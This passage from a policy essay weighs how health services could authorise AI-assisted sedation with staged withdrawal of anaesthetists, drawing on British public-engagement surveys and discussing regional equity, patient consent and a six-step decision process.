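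The useful part of licensing is that permission starts small and grows with evidence. A device could be authorised in stages in the same way without gaining the legal standing of a practitioner, and people and organisations would remain responsible.

### What the public wants

Experts can estimate how many patients will die under each staffing rule, but they have no special authority on how to weigh the death of someone during a procedure against the death of someone who couldn't get one. So a society has to find out what its members think. The British commission and its partners did this in several ways.

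| Exercise | People | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| National online survey, 2025 | 8,000 members of the public | Support falls sharply for fully autonomous systems, especially in clinical decisions |
| Ipsos panel recruited from random addresses, December 2025 | 2,214 adults | Removing human oversight makes every tested use less acceptable |
| Workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, spring 2026 | 78 members of the public | Accuracy is the top priority, and human oversight a critical condition |
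| Online focus groups, March 2026 | 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability | AI should support professional judgement, not replace it |

The workshops came closest to a citizens' jury. Participants heard from experts, worked through real uses of AI and discussed the trade-offs over three sessions. (The commission's engagement report lists 75 participants, while the MHRA reports 78.) The results also fit an older Health Foundation review of 32 British studies, which found human oversight to be the most consistent condition for accepting AI, though most of those studies used hypothetical situations.

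People clearly want a human involved, but these findings don't show what kind of person they want. A survey that asked people to choose between an anaesthetist, a nurse and an assistant with a stop button would be more useful for deciding how to staff procedures.

The surveys repeatedly find that the public also tends to put safety before speed, but the two are hard to separate when waiting is itself dangerous. In the Ipsos survey, many people thought AI should be at least as safe as the best health professionals. In the earlier invented example, that standard would rule out technicians with AI, even though the on-site rule led to more deaths overall. Juries should see figures like these before they answer. Some jurors might still prefer the specialist, but they would know that this choice meant more deaths.

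### May poorer regions have less?

A single national rule can leave remote districts with no service, even though it sounds fair. Allowing a lower level of human presence where specialists are scarce could save lives there, but it could also give official approval to second-rate care. Unpaid carers in the British focus groups warned against a two-tier system, and workshop participants wanted no group to get worse care because of AI.

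Whether a group gets worse care depends on what care its members would otherwise get. Much of the world already has tiers of care, and the projected shortage of American doctors is far worse outside the cities, so applying the same rule to everyone would not make their care equal.

The stronger worry is that a temporary arrangement may last for decades, because the government has less reason to recruit a specialist once a technician runs the clinic. Permission could therefore depend on a measured shortage, such as a long wait or a long journey, and expire unless the shortage continues. Patients who prefer a specialist could get help with travel. Some requirements, such as having someone present who can open a sedated patient's airway, should be the same in every region.

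The people who live in the district should also have a say in this decision, because a jury drawn mainly from places with plenty of doctors would be choosing how much risk other people should take.

### Telling patients, and letting them refuse

People in the British research wanted to know when AI was part of their care. The focus groups also wanted to be able to speak to a person and to opt out. The commission recommended a "proportionate" approach to informing patients.

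Patients may care at least as much about who is treating them. Relatives told Leng that confusion between physician associates and doctors had contributed to the deaths in their families, and that they would have sought further help had they known no doctor had been consulted. A notice about AI would not have helped them. Before a procedure, staff should tell the patient who will operate, where the nearest specialist will be, and who will act in an emergency. This takes a minute and doesn't require explaining how the software works.

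A right to refuse is harder to provide, because it means little without an alternative. Suppose a clinic treats 5,000 patients a year and 10% refuse the AI-assisted procedure. The clinic would need a specialist for 500 procedures a year, or about ten a week, which one visiting doctor might manage in a day or two each week. These cases would also help maintain the doctor's skills. If half the patients refused, the clinic would be short of specialists again.

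A reasonable rule would let anyone refuse without losing their place in the queue for a specialist, though they should be told that this queue may be longer. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, and an unconscious patient can't answer, so the safety of the arrangement should never depend on consent.

### A sequence for deciding

Suppose a company produces a successor to Sedasys and wants endoscopy teams to use it with no anaesthetist on site. A health service could decide in six steps.

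1. **Define the task.** The service names the procedure, the patients it covers, the machine and its software version. It also assigns each job to someone, above all rescue. "Sedating fairly healthy adults for colonoscopy, with a nurse who does nothing else and has passed an airway test" is a task that people can study. "AI sedation" is not.
2. **Name the comparator.** Some units now have an anaesthetist in the room, some have a nurse giving older drugs, and some have a waiting list. Each needs its own comparison and its own permission.
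3. **Fix the threshold.** Statisticians work out what a given number of cases could show, and clinicians estimate the harm on each side. A citizens' jury then considers how much risk is acceptable, and a minister or other accountable official adopts a figure, with reasons. This has to happen before anyone sees results.
4. **Withdraw the specialist in stages.** The anaesthetist starts in the room, moves to the corridor once the teams have met the threshold, and leaves the site only after a further test. If rescues fail or the software changes substantially, the anaesthetist moves closer again.
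5. **Publish incidents.** The service reports every rescue and serious near miss, along with the total number of cases, the staff present and where the specialist was. Without the total, ten incidents could mean a dangerous machine or a very popular one.
6. **Set a review date.** The service announces in advance when it will decide again and what will happen if the evidence is still incomplete.

Capture is the most obvious threat. Anaesthetists could set a threshold that no team can meet, and the manufacturer could choose easy patients and a weak comparator. Both have knowledge the service needs, so the panel should still hear their evidence, in public, without giving them a vote. The people who decide should have no income at stake in the result, and someone other than the company should analyse the data. Fixing the threshold early also helps, since neither side then knows which figure will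 suit it. These measures don't fully protect the service, because the panel still depends on insiders to explain what can go wrong.

Delay can be as harmful as a bad decision. If 100,000 people became eligible each year in the invented example, keeping the on-site rule when on-call cover was enough would lead to about seven more deaths a year. The studies that might have lifted the restriction on Sedasys stopped when the company gave up on the product. A health service or insurer that would benefit from the results should pay for at least part of such research, so that it can continue if the company drops the product.

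What happens if no decision is made by the review date also affects who has a reason to stall. The manufacturer would gain by withholding data if the default were to remove the specialist, and opponents would gain by prolonging the argument if the default were to bring the specialist back everywhere. The safest default is for each unit to stay at the stage it has already qualified for, except that a unit that has not reported its cases moves back one stage.

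Irreversibility is the hardest problem to fix, because step 4 works only if there are still specialists to bring back. An anaesthetist in Britain needs about nine years of training after medical school. If a government cuts training posts as soon as the first units succeed and discovers a fault in year five, it could have nobody to send until new trainees qualify in year fourteen. It should therefore leave training numbers alone until after the review, and keep anaesthetists giving sedation at some units. Those units would also provide a continuing comparison, but keeping them would give up some of the savings that made the machine attractive.
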